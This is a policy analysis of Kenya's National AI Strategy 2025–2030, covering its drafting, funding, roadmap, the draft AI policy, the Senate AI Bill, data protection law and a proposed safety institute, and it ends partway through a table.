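# Kenya's National AI Strategy 2025–2030: what has been carried out and what critics say

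## What did Kenya's AI strategy promise?

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030 is a five-year government plan for building, using and governing artificial intelligence (AI) in Kenya. The Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy launched it in Nairobi on 27 March 2025. William Kabogo, the ministry's Cabinet Secretary (minister), presented it to more than 500 people from government, industry and academia, according to *Poised to be an AI powerhouse*, an article on BMZ Digital.Global, the German development ministry's digital site.

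The ministry's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) sets out a vision of Kenya as "a regional leader in AI R&D, innovation and commercialization", and the ministry wants the country to become a net exporter of AI technology and services. The January draft, *Kenya National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025* (2025), had the phrase "an African leader" instead. The softer wording probably means little, because the final text's executive summary still positions Kenya as Africa's leading hub for new AI models.

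### Who wrote it, and with whose money

A government taskforce reported on AI and blockchain in 2019, and the National Digital Master Plan 2022–2032 called for a national AI strategy. Drafting of the strategy began on 8 April 2024, when the ministry and GIZ, the German government's development agency, gathered about 70 people in Nairobi, according to Digital Watch's *Kenya launches project to develop National AI Strategy*. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international data network, ran the project, and the European Union and Germany's development ministry paid for it through GIZ. The Kenyan ministry also thanks Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office for their support, but doesn't say how much either contributed.

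Seven of the eight people on the steering committee were ministry officials, and the eighth came from GIZ. The working group, which advised on the text, had a broader membership. The ministry says participants in three opening workshops voted for the group's members, who then met four times in person and twice online. The 24 people listed in the strategy's annex include staff of the telephone company Safaricom, Microsoft, the Kenya Bankers Association, the Ministry of Defence and several law firms and startups, along with four people from GIZ and three from the ministry.

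The Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT), a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, has written favourably about the strategy, but it also took part in the drafting. CIPIT's *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030* explains that the centre's director, Melissa Omino, was the project's legal expert, that a colleague sat in the working group, and that the strategy's table of stakeholders is based on a framework by CIPIT researchers. The Kenya ICT Action Network (KICTANet), a civil society network on technology policy, followed the process from outside and has no one listed under its name in the working group. Gichohi's *Kenya's Path to AI* reported on the April 2024 meeting for KICTANet, and KICTANet's *Contribute to the Draft Kenya AI Strategy 2025* asked the network's members for comments on the draft in January 2025.

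The drafters gathered evidence through interviews, focus groups, town halls at innovation hubs in the counties, and an online survey. People at the town halls worried about job losses, a wider digital divide, misinformation and privacy. Some asked the government to consider a welfare system for workers who lose their jobs to AI. The final list of projects includes no such system; the closest entry is a review of employment law.

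The survey drew answers from 17 of Kenya's 47 counties, mostly from academics, civil society and companies. The ministry does not give the number of respondents, so the survey is weak evidence of what Kenyans at large think. Respondents' top priority was research and development. Some wanted AI to develop before the state regulates it, while others wanted clear laws from the outset.

The public had less than a week to comment on the draft. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Information, Communications, and Technology opened consultation on draft National Artificial* dates the consultation from 14 to 19 January 2025, and the ministry's notice (2025) did not appear on the government's advertising page until 15 January. The final version adds safety audits, a plan to define "AI rights", and a framework for including women and people with disabilities. It is impossible to trace whether any of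 these additions came from the public, because the ministry's chapter on method describes two validation workshops but does not mention the written comments.

### From goals to indicators

The strategy has seven themes, which the ministry divides into three pillars and four enablers. The pillars are the things Kenya means to build:

- **Digital infrastructure:** broadband, data centres, green power for them, chip-making and cybersecurity.
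- **Data:** rules and standards for sharing data, and better datasets for training AI models.
- **Research and innovation:** research centres, support for startups, and procurement rules that favour Kenyan products.

The enablers are the conditions for building them. Governance covers policy, law and safety standards. Talent ranges from school lessons to work visas for foreign specialists. Investment covers public and private money. The last enabler is ethics, equity and inclusion.

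According to the January draft, the drafters compared Kenya's strengths and limitations with its opportunities and challenges and listed 593 options. They graded each option from A to D, with A meaning "vital to survival as Kenya", then kept the A options and sorted them into these themes.

Under each theme, the ministry sets one goal and several objectives. Each objective has flagship projects (named pieces of work), the intermediate outcomes they should bring about, and indicators to measure those outcomes. The seven themes have 27 objectives and close to 90 flagship projects in total.

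The strategy's goal for digital infrastructure is to modernise the national network so that people can use and develop AI. One objective under that goal is to enhance the country's high-performance computing clusters, the linked machines that can train large models. The only flagship project for this objective is to build "three TIA 942 (ANSI standard) AI-capable data centres within 5 years". TIA-942 is an American industry standard for building and running data centres. The ministry expects the project to increase computing power in Kenya and the capacity to train models there. Its indicators are the number of local data centres that meet the standard and the share of public-sector computing capacity that joins the cluster.

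The strategy promises three new data centres, but its indicator counts every local centre that meets the standard. Kenya already had several private data centres when the ministry wrote the strategy. The strategy also does not say who will build the new ones, so anyone checking the promise in 2030 will first have to decide whether a privately built centre counts.

### The promises that can be checked

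Much of the strategy is written in terms such as "nurture", "promote" and "enhance", which make it hard to tell whether a promise has been broken. Some projects are more concrete, and the table lists the main ones as the strategy describes them, with the indicators for each project's objective.

| Flagship project | Deadline in the text | Indicators for the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Three AI-capable data centres (1.2.1) | Within five years | Local data centres meeting the standard; share of public-sector computing in the cluster |
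| A national semiconductor plant making AI chips (1.4.2) | Within five years | Cost of computing devices; semiconductors made and exported; new jobs |
| An online toolkit for startups, with free cloud credits and development tools "to 500 AI startups" (3.4.3) | None | New hires in AI development and deployment |
| A national AI and emerging technology innovation fund (6.2.1) | None | Share of the National Research Fund going to AI; AI startups in special economic zones |
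| A national AI and emerging technologies policy (5.1.1) | None | Policies implemented |
| A national AI risk and safety institute (5.2.3) | None | Ethical and safety policies and regulations adopted |
| A mandatory ethical impact assessment process for public-sector AI (7.1.1) | None | Fall in reported incidents of unsafe or harmful AI |
| A complaints and redress mechanism for citizens (7.1.4) | None | Fall in reported incidents of unsafe or harmful AI |

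Only the data centres and the chip plant have their own deadlines. The ministry does not say when the five years start, but they end in March 2030 if counted from the launch. The only date for the other promises is the end of the strategy's period.

Some of the strategy's promises are less firm than a summary suggests. The 500 startups appear in brackets, as an example of what the toolkit could offer. The strategy gives no amount for the innovation fund, but says the money should come from the 2% of GDP for research and development in the National Research Fund. The safety institute gets one line, "Develop a national AI risk and safety institute", with no mandate, staff or parent body. The ministry suggests the Commission on Administrative Justice, Kenya's ombudsman, as one possible body to handle complaints.

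The indicator for the complaints mechanism could also be misleading, because the ministry would count a fall in reported incidents as success. A complaints channel that people know about and trust should bring more reports, at least at first. A low count could equally mean that nobody knew where to complain.

The strategy sets few numerical targets elsewhere. The ministry wants two public-private partnership projects within five years, training for at least 1,000 potential investors, and publicity for at least 50 successful technology startups. Most other indicators only name a quantity to measure ("number of", "% of"), without a baseline or target, so an official could report progress on almost any of them after a single new dataset or course.

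The strategy's "priority use cases" are even weaker commitments. They include a maternal health chatbot in local languages, intelligent tutoring systems, and fertiliser recommendations for farmers. The ministry describes the health projects as "under consideration" and gives no dates for any of the use cases.

### The weaknesses the ministry admits

The strategy lists Kenya's limitations in a table, and regulation is prominent among them. Kenya had no law specific to AI, and the ministry judged existing statutes, including the 2019 Data Protection Act, insufficient for the complexities of AI. It also called regulation fragmented, with several bodies working independently and inconsistently, and said the resulting uncertainty deters investment and leaves citizens open to harm.

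The ministry reports a "huge shortage" of experts who can design and train AI models suited to Kenya. Only 25% of university graduates complete a science, technology, engineering or mathematics course, and people interviewed for the strategy said that many Kenyans working in AI remain stuck in entry-level jobs such as data annotation, which means labelling the examples from which models learn. The published entry on skills still contains an editor's instruction, apparently never acted on, to expand the definition to cover non-technical professionals.

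The ministry's most consequential admission for the plan is that Kenyan AI "heavily relies on funding and support from international organisations and private companies". It adds that the lack of government-funded AI research could undermine the field's long-term independence. Interviewees also complained that donors coordinate poorly and that big technology companies crowd out smaller Kenyan firms.

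Yet the strategy's table of strengths includes the research labs of Microsoft, Google and other foreign companies, and a $1 billion commitment by Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42 to digital infrastructure. Foreign money can build capacity and create dependence at once, but the ministry does not say how much dependence it would accept or what it would turn down. The drafting of the strategy is itself a small example of this dependence, since the European Union and Germany paid for it.

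The ministry also reports that government officials and innovators both worried that politics, rather than need, could decide which sectors get AI projects. It offers no rule for choosing among the 90 or so flagships if money runs short.

### Legal status and monitoring

The strategy is a policy document without the force of law. Bowmans' *Kenya* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes it as a framework to guide AI adoption and governance. The strategy promises "mandatory" ethical impact assessments, but these will bind public bodies only once a law, regulation or other binding instruction requires them. Existing statutes such as the Data Protection Act apply to AI systems regardless of the strategy.

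The ministry planned to introduce binding rules on AI late, after starting with a "soft regulatory framework" and testing rules in regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed conditions). It would write an AI act "as AI matures in Kenya". EY's *Kenya releases the National AI Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) interpreted this as a gradual move towards formal regulation and told businesses to watch for new rules over the five years. A draft national policy and a separate AI Bill, sponsored by a senator rather than the ministry, appeared in 2026.

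The strategy provides little for monitoring beyond its indicators. The executive summary lists "creating a monitoring and evaluation framework" among the milestones still ahead, so the ministry launched the plan before it had a way to track progress. The tables of projects have no column for cost, responsible agency or date, and the document has no chapter on implementation or budget. *Kenya launches National AI strategy with Ksh.152B implementation budget* (Kimani, 2025) reported a budget of Sh152 billion (about US$1.18 billion) on launch day, but readers cannot match that sum to particular projects from the strategy alone. A separate implementation roadmap followed in December 2025.

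Thirteen months after the launch, Kenya's official contact point described the strategy's monitoring and evaluation arrangements to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that keeps a public database of national AI policies. The OECD entry, *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026), answers "Yes" to whether a monitoring mechanism exists, citing the strategy's own goals and indicators and a monitoring and evaluation framework that the strategy "provides for". On whether anyone has evaluated the strategy, the entry reads "Not yet, but an evaluation is foreseen", with no date.

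## Has the government funded the strategy and delivered its programmes?

The Sh152 billion that people quote as the strategy's budget is an estimate of its cost. The two national budgets since the launch gave the whole information and communications technology (ICT) sector a total of Sh21.3 billion, and none of the main items the press listed was for AI. Some of that money serves the strategy's aims, especially the funds for broadband, but much of it pays for work the government began before it had an AI strategy.

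### Where the Sh152 billion comes from

On launch day, Kimani wrote for the news site Citizen Digital that the government "requires at least Ksh.152 billion" to carry out the strategy by 2030, half of it for digital infrastructure. Kimani credits "the report" with the figure, but the strategy's chapters on projects and investment don't contain it. In *Kenya unveils Ksh 152B AI development plan*, for the state broadcaster KBC, Owili and Aoko instead linked the figure to William Kabogo's launch speech. They reported that the minister said the government would set up a team to help key sectors take up AI, at a cost of Sh152 billion.

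The estimate can therefore be traced to the launch event, and neither report breaks it down beyond the half for infrastructure. It is unclear whether the sum includes private investment or covers the most expensive promises. A large modern chip factory can cost several billion dollars, so the national semiconductor plant alone could exceed the whole estimate.

CIPIT's *Kenya's Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan*, a 2025 review of the first steps after the launch, describes the government as fully committed financially and "allocating a substantial USD 1.19 billion". Its footnote for this claim cites an August 2025 ITWeb Africa news article about training public servants. The total and the 50% share for infrastructure match the launch-day figures, so this is very probably the same estimate of required funding, described as an allocation.

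The government could not have allocated five years of funding at the launch. The National Treasury's *Budget Summary for the Fiscal Year 2025/26 and Supporting Information* (2025) explains that, under the Constitution and the Public Finance Management Act, the Cabinet Secretary for finance must submit the budget to the National Assembly, which approves spending one year at a time. The first full budget after the launch was for 2025/26.

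Later reporting supports Kimani's version. In March 2026, The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* called the cost a financing challenge that the government had "yet to fully resolve". In November 2026, Kihaki's *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears* reported that the government had no dedicated budget allocation for AI.

### What the budgets contain

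Treasury Cabinet Secretary John Mbadi proposed Sh8.6 billion for the digital and creative economy in 2026/27, down from Sh12.7 billion for ICT the year before. Mwanaspoti's *ICT allocation drops to Sh8.6 billion in Budget* lists the main items for both years. The table groups some of the smaller items.

| Item (Sh billion) | 2025/26 | 2026/27 |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya Digital Economy Acceleration Project, backed by the World Bank | 3.7 | 4.3 |
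| Data centre and smart city facilities at Konza | 3.1 | Not stated |
| Kenya Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, at Konza | 2.3 | Not stated |
| Digital superhighway, government shared services and digital hubs | 1.4 | About 1.1 |
| Maintenance of fibre and county networks | 1.0 | About 1.8 |
| Electronic government procurement | 0.7 | Not stated |
| ICT infrastructure management | Not stated | About 0.5 |
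| Remainder without a named purpose | About 0.5 | About 0.9 |
| **Total** | **12.7** | **8.6** |

The Sh152 billion estimate comes to Sh30.4 billion a year if spread evenly over five years. The entire ICT allocation was 42% of that in 2025/26 and 28% in 2026/27. The infrastructure half of the estimate alone, Sh15.2 billion a year, is more than the entire ICT allocation in either year.

The drop between the two years may be smaller than it looks. The 2025/26 total included Sh5.4 billion for the two Konza items, but Mbadi did not say how much Konza would receive in 2026/27. Without those items, the 2025/26 total is Sh7.3 billion, so funding for the rest of the sector may have risen. It is unclear whether Konza lost its funding or the Treasury counted it elsewhere.

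The comparison with Sh30.4 billion a year also leaves out any spending outside the ICT budget. Private companies and donors can pay for data centres, training or research directly, and the counties and the health, education and agriculture ministries could buy AI systems from their own funds. Spending on a plan like this would probably start low and rise as construction begins. The figures are also allocations, which can differ from what ministries spend.

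Parts of the strategy have funding even without an AI line in the budget. The World Bank-backed project pays for broadband, digital skills and online government services, and a national broadband programme is the strategy's first flagship project. The parts specific to AI have no visible source of money: computing power for training models, the innovation fund, research grants, and the free cloud credits that the strategy suggests for startups.

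### A roadmap with dates but no prices

The government released an implementation roadmap on 31 December 2025, nine months after the strategy's launch. *National AI Strategy 2025-2030 Implementation Roadmap*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation, lists the roadmap as "under deliberation", so its targets may not yet be settled policy.

The roadmap replaces the strategy's seven themes with five actions:

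- Build digital infrastructure, including data centres, fibre and 5G.
- Create a national dataset and large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.
- Put AI to work in priority sectors.
- Develop research, talent and international cooperation.
- Promote agile governance and an inclusive culture.

Investment was one of the strategy's seven themes, but it has no section of its own in the roadmap, and the contents page lists no chapter on costs or financing. The roadmap does give sums for other countries, including $1.25 billion over five years for India's national AI mission. Kenya's Sh152 billion is nearly as much for a far smaller economy, so it matters more that there is no explanation of who would pay.

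The roadmap is most specific about networks and data centres, and it sets its targets beside a frank account of where Kenya stands.

| Area | Position reported in the roadmap | Target |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centres | Most centres are general-purpose, with too little capacity for training large models | Three national AI data centres by 2030 |
| Fibre | 13,590 km | 100,000 km, serving 40,000 schools, 20,000 government institutions and 13,000 health facilities |
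| Connectivity | 12% of households have fixed broadband | "100% digital connectivity" by 2027 |
| 5G | Safaricom and Airtel are expanding their networks | 20% of the population in the first phase (2025–2027), 50% in the second (2027–2029), 80% in the third (from 2029) |

The roadmap adds detail on the three data centres that the strategy promised. They should meet TIA-942 at level 3 or one of two comparable standards, which would let engineers service the equipment without shutting the centre down. They should also use geothermal energy from the Rift Valley and waste little electricity on cooling. The government would build the core centres "in-house" and share access to smaller regional ones. The roadmap still names no sites, contractors or responsible agency.

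The strategy mentions a target of more than 100,000 km of fibre by 2027, which comes from the earlier National Digital Master Plan 2022–2032. The roadmap's figure of 13,590 km probably covers only the state's network, since another passage gives the national backbone a similar length and, under the master plan, private companies would lay 48,000 km of the total. The state would still have to build very quickly. Its recent record includes 2,193 km across 19 underserved counties, or 88% of that programme's target. This is one of the few quantified results in the roadmap, but the work extends an existing connectivity drive and doesn't depend on the AI strategy.

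More cable may not solve the main problem. According to the roadmap, 4G signals reach 97% of the country, yet 65% of people remain offline because they can't afford devices or data. The same passage puts 4G use at 60%, which can hardly be right alongside the 65% figure, so at least one of them is probably wrong. If affordability keeps people offline, a plan whose infrastructure chapter is mostly about faster networks will first help those who are already connected.

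The roadmap's five actions take up 109 pages, including 26 on infrastructure and five on governance. A later section on improving laws adds about three more. Applications take up the most space, with 45 pages, 25 of them on industries such as tourism, seaports, railways and roads. Neither tourism nor transport was on the strategy's list of priority sectors. Agriculture was on the list, but none of the roadmap's diagrams has farming in its title. The section on "digital villages" may cover some of it. Overall, the roadmap is mostly an engineering plan, with little space for the safeguards that the strategy had presented as equally necessary. Page counts are a crude measure, however, since a short rule can matter more than a long network diagram.

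It is also unclear who wrote the roadmap. Its contents page lists no acknowledgements or contributors, whereas the strategy names its working group, technical experts and steering committee. Parts of the roadmap seem adapted from a general template. For example, the cybersecurity section tells "countries" to set goals suited to their own conditions. The roadmap also credits Stanford University with an index of government readiness for AI that the strategy correctly attributes to Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. These mistakes suggest that nobody checked the roadmap closely against the strategy it is meant to carry out, though they don't invalidate its targets.

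The timetable is also a problem, because the roadmap's phases for fibre, internet networks and links between data centres all run to 2035, five years after the strategy ends. The government could therefore keep to the roadmap and still miss the strategy's promises for 2030.

### Training 100,000 public servants

The best-known programme aims to give 100,000 public servants AI skills. It fits the strategy's project to educate government employees about ethical and inclusive AI, but the 100,000 target comes from the programme, not the strategy.

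CIPIT presents the programme as an effort that came after the strategy, but its footnote cites a notice from the ICT Authority, a state agency, dated 6 March 2025, three weeks before the strategy's launch. According to the notice's title, training would start by July. In August, the United Nations Development Programme reported that Kenya had validated a training blueprint, which suggests that training had been delayed or that only preparatory work had begun by then.

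The project has a regional centre of competence for digital and AI skills in the public service, and John Tanui, the ministry's Principal Secretary for ICT, co-chairs the centre's implementation board. Kenya also plans to share the training model with 37 other African countries. CIPIT does not report the programme's budget, its funder or how many people have been trained.

The training is meant to improve efficiency and decision-making in public services. A count of certificates would also show little about whether it has done so, because an official could finish a short course without changing how an office works. The strategy's indicator for this objective is the percentage increase in public awareness of AI, which does not measure change in the civil service.

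### Konza and the digital hubs

Konza Technopolis is a technology city that the government is building south-east of Nairobi. It had the largest share of the ICT allocation in 2025/26, with Sh3.1 billion for its data centre and smart city facilities and Sh2.3 billion for the new science and technology institute there. The World Bank-backed project has a larger total over the two budgets, at Sh8 billion.

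CIPIT presents Konza as evidence of the government's continuing commitment after the launch. It mentions the national data centre, an agreement with a "cyberschool" to train young people, and a planned AI centre of excellence run by the African Centre for Technology Studies, a research organisation. CIPIT's source for all three is the strategy itself, so they show only what Kenya had or was planning in March 2025. At the end of 2025, the roadmap still described Kenya as lacking the data centre capacity for advanced AI work, and said that unreliable power and high electricity prices made such centres hard to expand.

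The roadmap advises using existing facilities to save time and money, so an upgraded facility at Konza could become one of the three promised centres. This would be a sensible use of limited funds, but it would add less new capacity than the phrase "build three data centres" implies.

The digital hubs are a separate programme of community centres with free or cheap internet, where young people can find online work. At the strategy's launch, John Kiarie, the MP for Dagoretti South, spoke of developing 1,450 innovation hubs nationwide, according to Kimani. In the strategy, the government promises "collaborative AI innovation hubs" but doesn't give a number. A room with computers and an internet connection can be useful to a freelancer without supporting any AI development.

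The 2026/27 budget sets aside Sh400 million for establishing digital hubs. Divided among 1,450 sites, that is about Sh276,000 each (roughly US$2,100), enough for a few computers but not for a building, staff or years of electricity. The government could spend more per new site if some hubs are already open or have other funders, but Sh400 million is far too little to equip 1,450 AI innovation centres.

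### Foreign money and the ministry's answer

The largest single sum in the strategy is a US$1 billion commitment from two foreign companies, Microsoft and G42. Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy cites it as proof that the government "has mobilised financing and resources for local AI development". The package would include green infrastructure and AI models for local languages. If all the money arrived, it would equal about 85% of the Sh152 billion estimate, though it is unclear from the strategy and the launch reports whether the estimate includes it.

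The commitment was made before the strategy, and it does not show that any money has been spent. The roadmap's section on data centres does not mention Microsoft or G42. Its description of Kenya's computing capacity at the end of 2025 also indicates that no large new AI centre was running by then.

In November 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a second US$1 billion, the "AI for Development" initiative, for projects across Africa. Kenya can compete for a share, but the money isn't a grant to the Kenyan strategy. Michael Michie, chief executive of the Kenyan technology company EverseTech, told The Standard that the money would help Kenya most if it were spent on computing power, cloud capacity and the use of AI in public services, all of which Michie considers underfunded. Michie also wanted Kenya to insist on local capability, local control where needed, and benefits for the local economy.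 This is partly a criticism of the strategy, which welcomes foreign partnerships but sets no such conditions.

Research depends on foreign money too, as the ministry admits in the strategy. The International Science Council (2026), a global association of scientific organisations, found that foreign grants and multinational companies still provide most of Kenya's AI research funding. People interviewed for the strategy said that Kenya's AI efforts were often underfunded, and they asked for transparent ways of financing startups.

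The ministry's strategy proposes raising money through partnerships with private companies, incentives for pension funds, special economic zones and the innovation fund. At the launch, Kabogo promised to send Parliament an AI Bill within four months that would provide a framework for funding as well as regulation. The AI Bill that reached the Senate in 2026 came from Senator Karen Nyamu instead.

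CIPIT is more optimistic. It sees "strong political and financial commitment" in the early steps and says the challenge is now disciplined execution. The training board and the roadmap make the political commitment plausible, but the claim of financial commitment relies heavily on treating Sh152 billion as money already allocated. Execution is also hard to judge from outside because the ministry set few baselines and the OECD's 2026 entry lists no evaluation yet.

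## Which institutions and rules exist, and can they be enforced?

In December 2026, Kenya still had no AI law or AI regulator. The government had set up a Cabinet committee on AI and published a non-binding draft policy. People harmed by an AI system had to rely on older laws, mainly the Data Protection Act, which regulates the use of personal data rather than AI itself.

### A policy first, a statute later

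The gap is partly deliberate, because the strategy puts a national policy and non-binding rules ahead of an AI statute. Meanwhile, according to EY (2025), the government would review its employment, intellectual property and cybercrime laws and try to harmonise digital, tax and cybersecurity laws across East and Central Africa.

At the launch, William Kabogo reportedly promised an AI bill within four months, a much faster timetable than this. That would have put a bill before Parliament by late July 2025. There is no public record of a bill from the ministry, and a year after that deadline the ministry's draft policy still described an AI act as future work.

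Drafting of the policy began in November 2025 with a workshop in Nairobi, which the ministry ran with KICTANet and UK International Development, according to TechAfrica News (2025). KICTANet watched the strategy's drafting from outside but is a partner in the policy, so it no longer comments as an outsider. The news site iAfrica reported that the drafting committee hoped to finish by June 2026. Mary Kerema, the government's secretary for ICT and e-government, described the policy as a framework "from which strategies can be developed", although Kenya had already launched its strategy.

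On 30 June 2026, the Cabinet created a Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence. According to the Cabinet dispatch reported in Etyang's *Cabinet establishes AI committee to drive artificial intelligence agenda* (2026), its tasks are to coordinate AI policy across government, oversee the writing of governance frameworks, and promote innovation, jobs and better public services. Neither Etyang nor CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* names any members. The reported mandate does not give the committee power to inspect an AI system, fine a company or hear a complaint. CIPIT thinks the committee could be useful for high-level coordination between ministries. It could help resolve questions about mandates and resources, keep the strategy, the draft policy and new laws consistent, and decide which flagship projects come first, which matters because the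 strategy has no dedicated AI budget.

Two days later, Deputy President Kithure Kindiki chaired a "Joint Committee of Cabinet" on Kenya's readiness for AI, according to The Star's *[PHOTOS] Kindiki chairs Cabinet committee meeting on AI preparedness* (2026). That committee could be the new one under another name, but the article doesn't say so.

The ministry missed its June target for the policy and opened the draft for comment on 21 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. The public had until 4 August to respond, about twice as long as it had for the strategy. There is no public record that the government has adopted a final version. *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 4 December that a Senate committee wanted AI legislation to wait for a national policy, which suggests that the policy was still unfinished.

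### What the draft policy would do

The draft covers AI in every sector of the economy. According to the news site Khusoko, the draft would also apply to technologies such as blockchain and quantum computing if they meet two of four tests, which include rapid change and gaps in existing law.

Kenya's draft AI policy would place more obligations on riskier AI systems. High-risk systems would need impact assessments and independent audits, and the government would keep a public registry of the AI systems that public bodies use, according to Techpoint Africa's *Kenya’s draft AI policy is open for public feedback*. People would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. Ogada (2026) reports in *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans’ data* that they could also question important automated decisions or ask for a review.

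*Kenya's AI governance framework continues to take shape*, a briefing by Bowmans lawyers Issaias and Khaoma, explains that the draft also covers foreign providers whose systems people use in Kenya, or whose outputs have "direct and foreseeable effects" there. A provider could fall under the rules without aiming its product at Kenyans. The Cabinet Secretary could accept compliance with an equivalent foreign regime, but nobody has yet written the criteria for equivalence. Critical systems would have to run on servers inside Kenya. Even with a clear rule, Kenya would struggle to enforce a penalty against a company with no staff or assets in the country.

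Issaias and Khaoma point out that the draft creates no legally binding obligations. It leaves liability, insurance and compensation to future legislation, and the other duties also need a statute to become binding. Techpoint Africa is therefore wrong, for now, to call the draft's standards for protecting data workers "binding".

The timetable for compliance is also slow. According to Khusoko, operators of existing systems would have two years from the policy's start to complete a risk assessment, or three years if the system is high-risk. The systems most likely to hurt people could therefore run unassessed for longest, though they may need the extra time because their assessments are harder. If the policy took effect in January 2027, the deadline for high-risk systems would be January 2030, two months before the strategy's five years end. The draft exempts personal, non-commercial use and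 research that never affects the public.

### How the AI Bill would work

Senator Karen Nyamu's AI Bill would have introduced binding rules without trying non-binding ones first. It was published on 19 February 2026 and had its first reading in the Senate on 2 April. A digest by the Parliament of Kenya, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), explains how the bill would work.

An AI Commissioner would enforce the law and sort AI systems into four classes by risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Using an unacceptable-risk system would be an offence unless regulations exempt it. TechTrendsKE's *Kenya’s Plan To Police Artificial Intelligence Begins With One Office* (2026) notes that the Bill borrows this structure from the European Union's AI Act. The Bill is less specific than the EU law about which uses are banned.

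The high-risk class covers systems in healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration. Before launching one, a company would have to assess its risks and its effects on human rights, and act on what it found. It would also have to keep records of its training data and be able to explain the system's decisions. The Commissioner could audit systems, inspect premises, investigate complaints and keep a public register of high-risk systems. Companies could test products under supervision in sandboxes, and products that address national needs would get priority.

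The Bill has two levels of penalty:

| Maximum penalty | Main offences |
|---|---|
| Sh5 million (about US$39,000), two years in prison, or both | Using a banned system; launching a high-risk system without the required assessment; breaking sandbox conditions; failing to assess effects on jobs; making harmful synthetic media of a person without consent |
| Sh1 million, six months in prison, or both | Failing to disclose required information; breaching ethical guidelines in a way that causes harm; obstructing the Commissioner's office |

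Directors who knew of an offence and failed to exercise due diligence would also be guilty.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a University of Nairobi legal analysis, Latif (2026) considers the Commissioner's independence the Bill's most important structural contribution. That independence is limited because the President could remove the Commissioner on the Cabinet Secretary's recommendation, for reasons that include "incompetence". However, the Public Service Commission would first investigate any complaint from the public.

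Latif also finds serious gaps in the Bill. Someone wrongly refused a loan would have a right to an explanation but no new right to sue for damages, so enforcement would depend on the Commissioner's capacity and willingness to act. The Bill would impose duties on a Kenyan bank that uses a language model built abroad, but not on the model's developer. Latif considers the funding, mainly parliamentary allocations and donations, far too weak for an office meant to supervise AI across the economy.

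### Why the Senate committee rejected it

The Senate's committee on information, communication and technology was due to report on the AI Bill by 2 May 2026. On 16 October, Ngugi (2026), *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reported that the committee had rejected it. The committee thought that heavy fines, criminal liability and constant compliance work would drive local developers out of a young market. Ngugi finds the concern reasonable, since many Kenyan AI firms are startups that adapt open-source tools on thin margins, but adds that the rejection leaves the problem the bill was meant to solve unaddressed.

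The penalties would have been harder on small companies than on large ones. A Sh5 million fine is trivial for a large bank but could close a startup, and a prison term is a bigger threat to a founder who runs everything than to a company with a compliance department. Ngugi mentions fines based on turnover, which would scale with a company's size, but Parliament's digest lists only fixed amounts.

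The number of systems that count as high-risk is probably a bigger burden. The strategy's examples of useful AI include a maternal health chatbot, tutoring systems and fertiliser advice for farmers. All three are in sectors the Bill treats as high-risk, so a small team building a fertiliser app could face the same basic assessments as a bank automating its lending.

The full Senate does not appear to have acted on the committee's advice. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), an entry on Mzalendo, a Kenyan site that tracks Parliament, listed the Bill at second reading with no recorded vote, but was last updated on 10 August. Whitehead's December article still refers to a recommendation that the Senate not proceed. The Bill was therefore probably still formally before the Senate in early December, with little chance of passing in its current form.

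### What the Data Protection Act can do

Kenya's Data Protection Act applies whenever an AI system processes personal data. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner enforces the Act and can investigate complaints, order an organisation to change its practices, and fine a company up to Sh5 million or 1% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. *AI laws and regulation in Kenya*, a guide by the law firm CMS, states that there is "currently no regulatory oversight of AI in Kenya", which is true of oversight specific to AI.

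The Act lets people see, correct or delete their data and object to its use. Most relevant to AI is their right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. This could matter a great deal in mobile lending, where, according to Latif, software scores borrowers in real time using their transactions, social networks and phone data. A borrower turned down by software alone can invoke this right. But because the right covers only solely automated decisions, a lender could try to evade it by having an employee approve each score without really checking it and then arguing that a human had made the decision. Latif gives no example of the office enforcing this right against an AI system, so it is hard to know how much protection it offers in practice.

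The Act also fits poorly with how developers build AI. It requires organisations to collect data for a specific, stated purpose, but Latif notes that developers typically train models on data collected for another purpose. The models then infer things about people that the data wasn't collected to reveal. Complying with a data law also doesn't show that a system works, since a diagnostic tool could handle every patient's records lawfully and still miss cancers.

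Enforcement can also come too late. The High Court ruled on Worldcoin in 2025, after the project had already scanned people's irises. In *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy*, Kambua (2026) reports that CIPESA, a regional digital policy group, wants such systems checked before they launch.

Other laws cover parts of the problem. The Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act punishes unauthorised access to computers, but someone can manipulate a chatbot with a cleverly worded request without gaining unauthorised access. The Central Bank's 2022 rules for digital lenders refer to algorithmic lending but, according to Latif, don't regulate how the algorithms make lending decisions.

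### The safety institute and other bodies on paper

The AI risk and safety institute that the strategy promised does not appear to exist yet. In July 2026, Ogada reported that the government would create a Kenya AI Safety Institute under the draft policy, but no public record shows that it has opened. In September, Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported that Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, saw growing momentum in AI safety talks after a meeting between the Kenyan and French presidents, but these talks do not show that the institute is operating.

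The institute's proposed powers are also unclear. Ogada describes a body that assesses high-risk systems before wide release, which suggests it could block a release. Techpoint Africa describes a technical centre that tests models, looks for ways to make them fail and tracks incidents. The institute would need legal authority to stop a launch, while testing would mainly require staff, computers and access to models.

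| Body | Role | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Data Protection Commissioner | Enforces the Data Protection Act | Exists, with legal powers |
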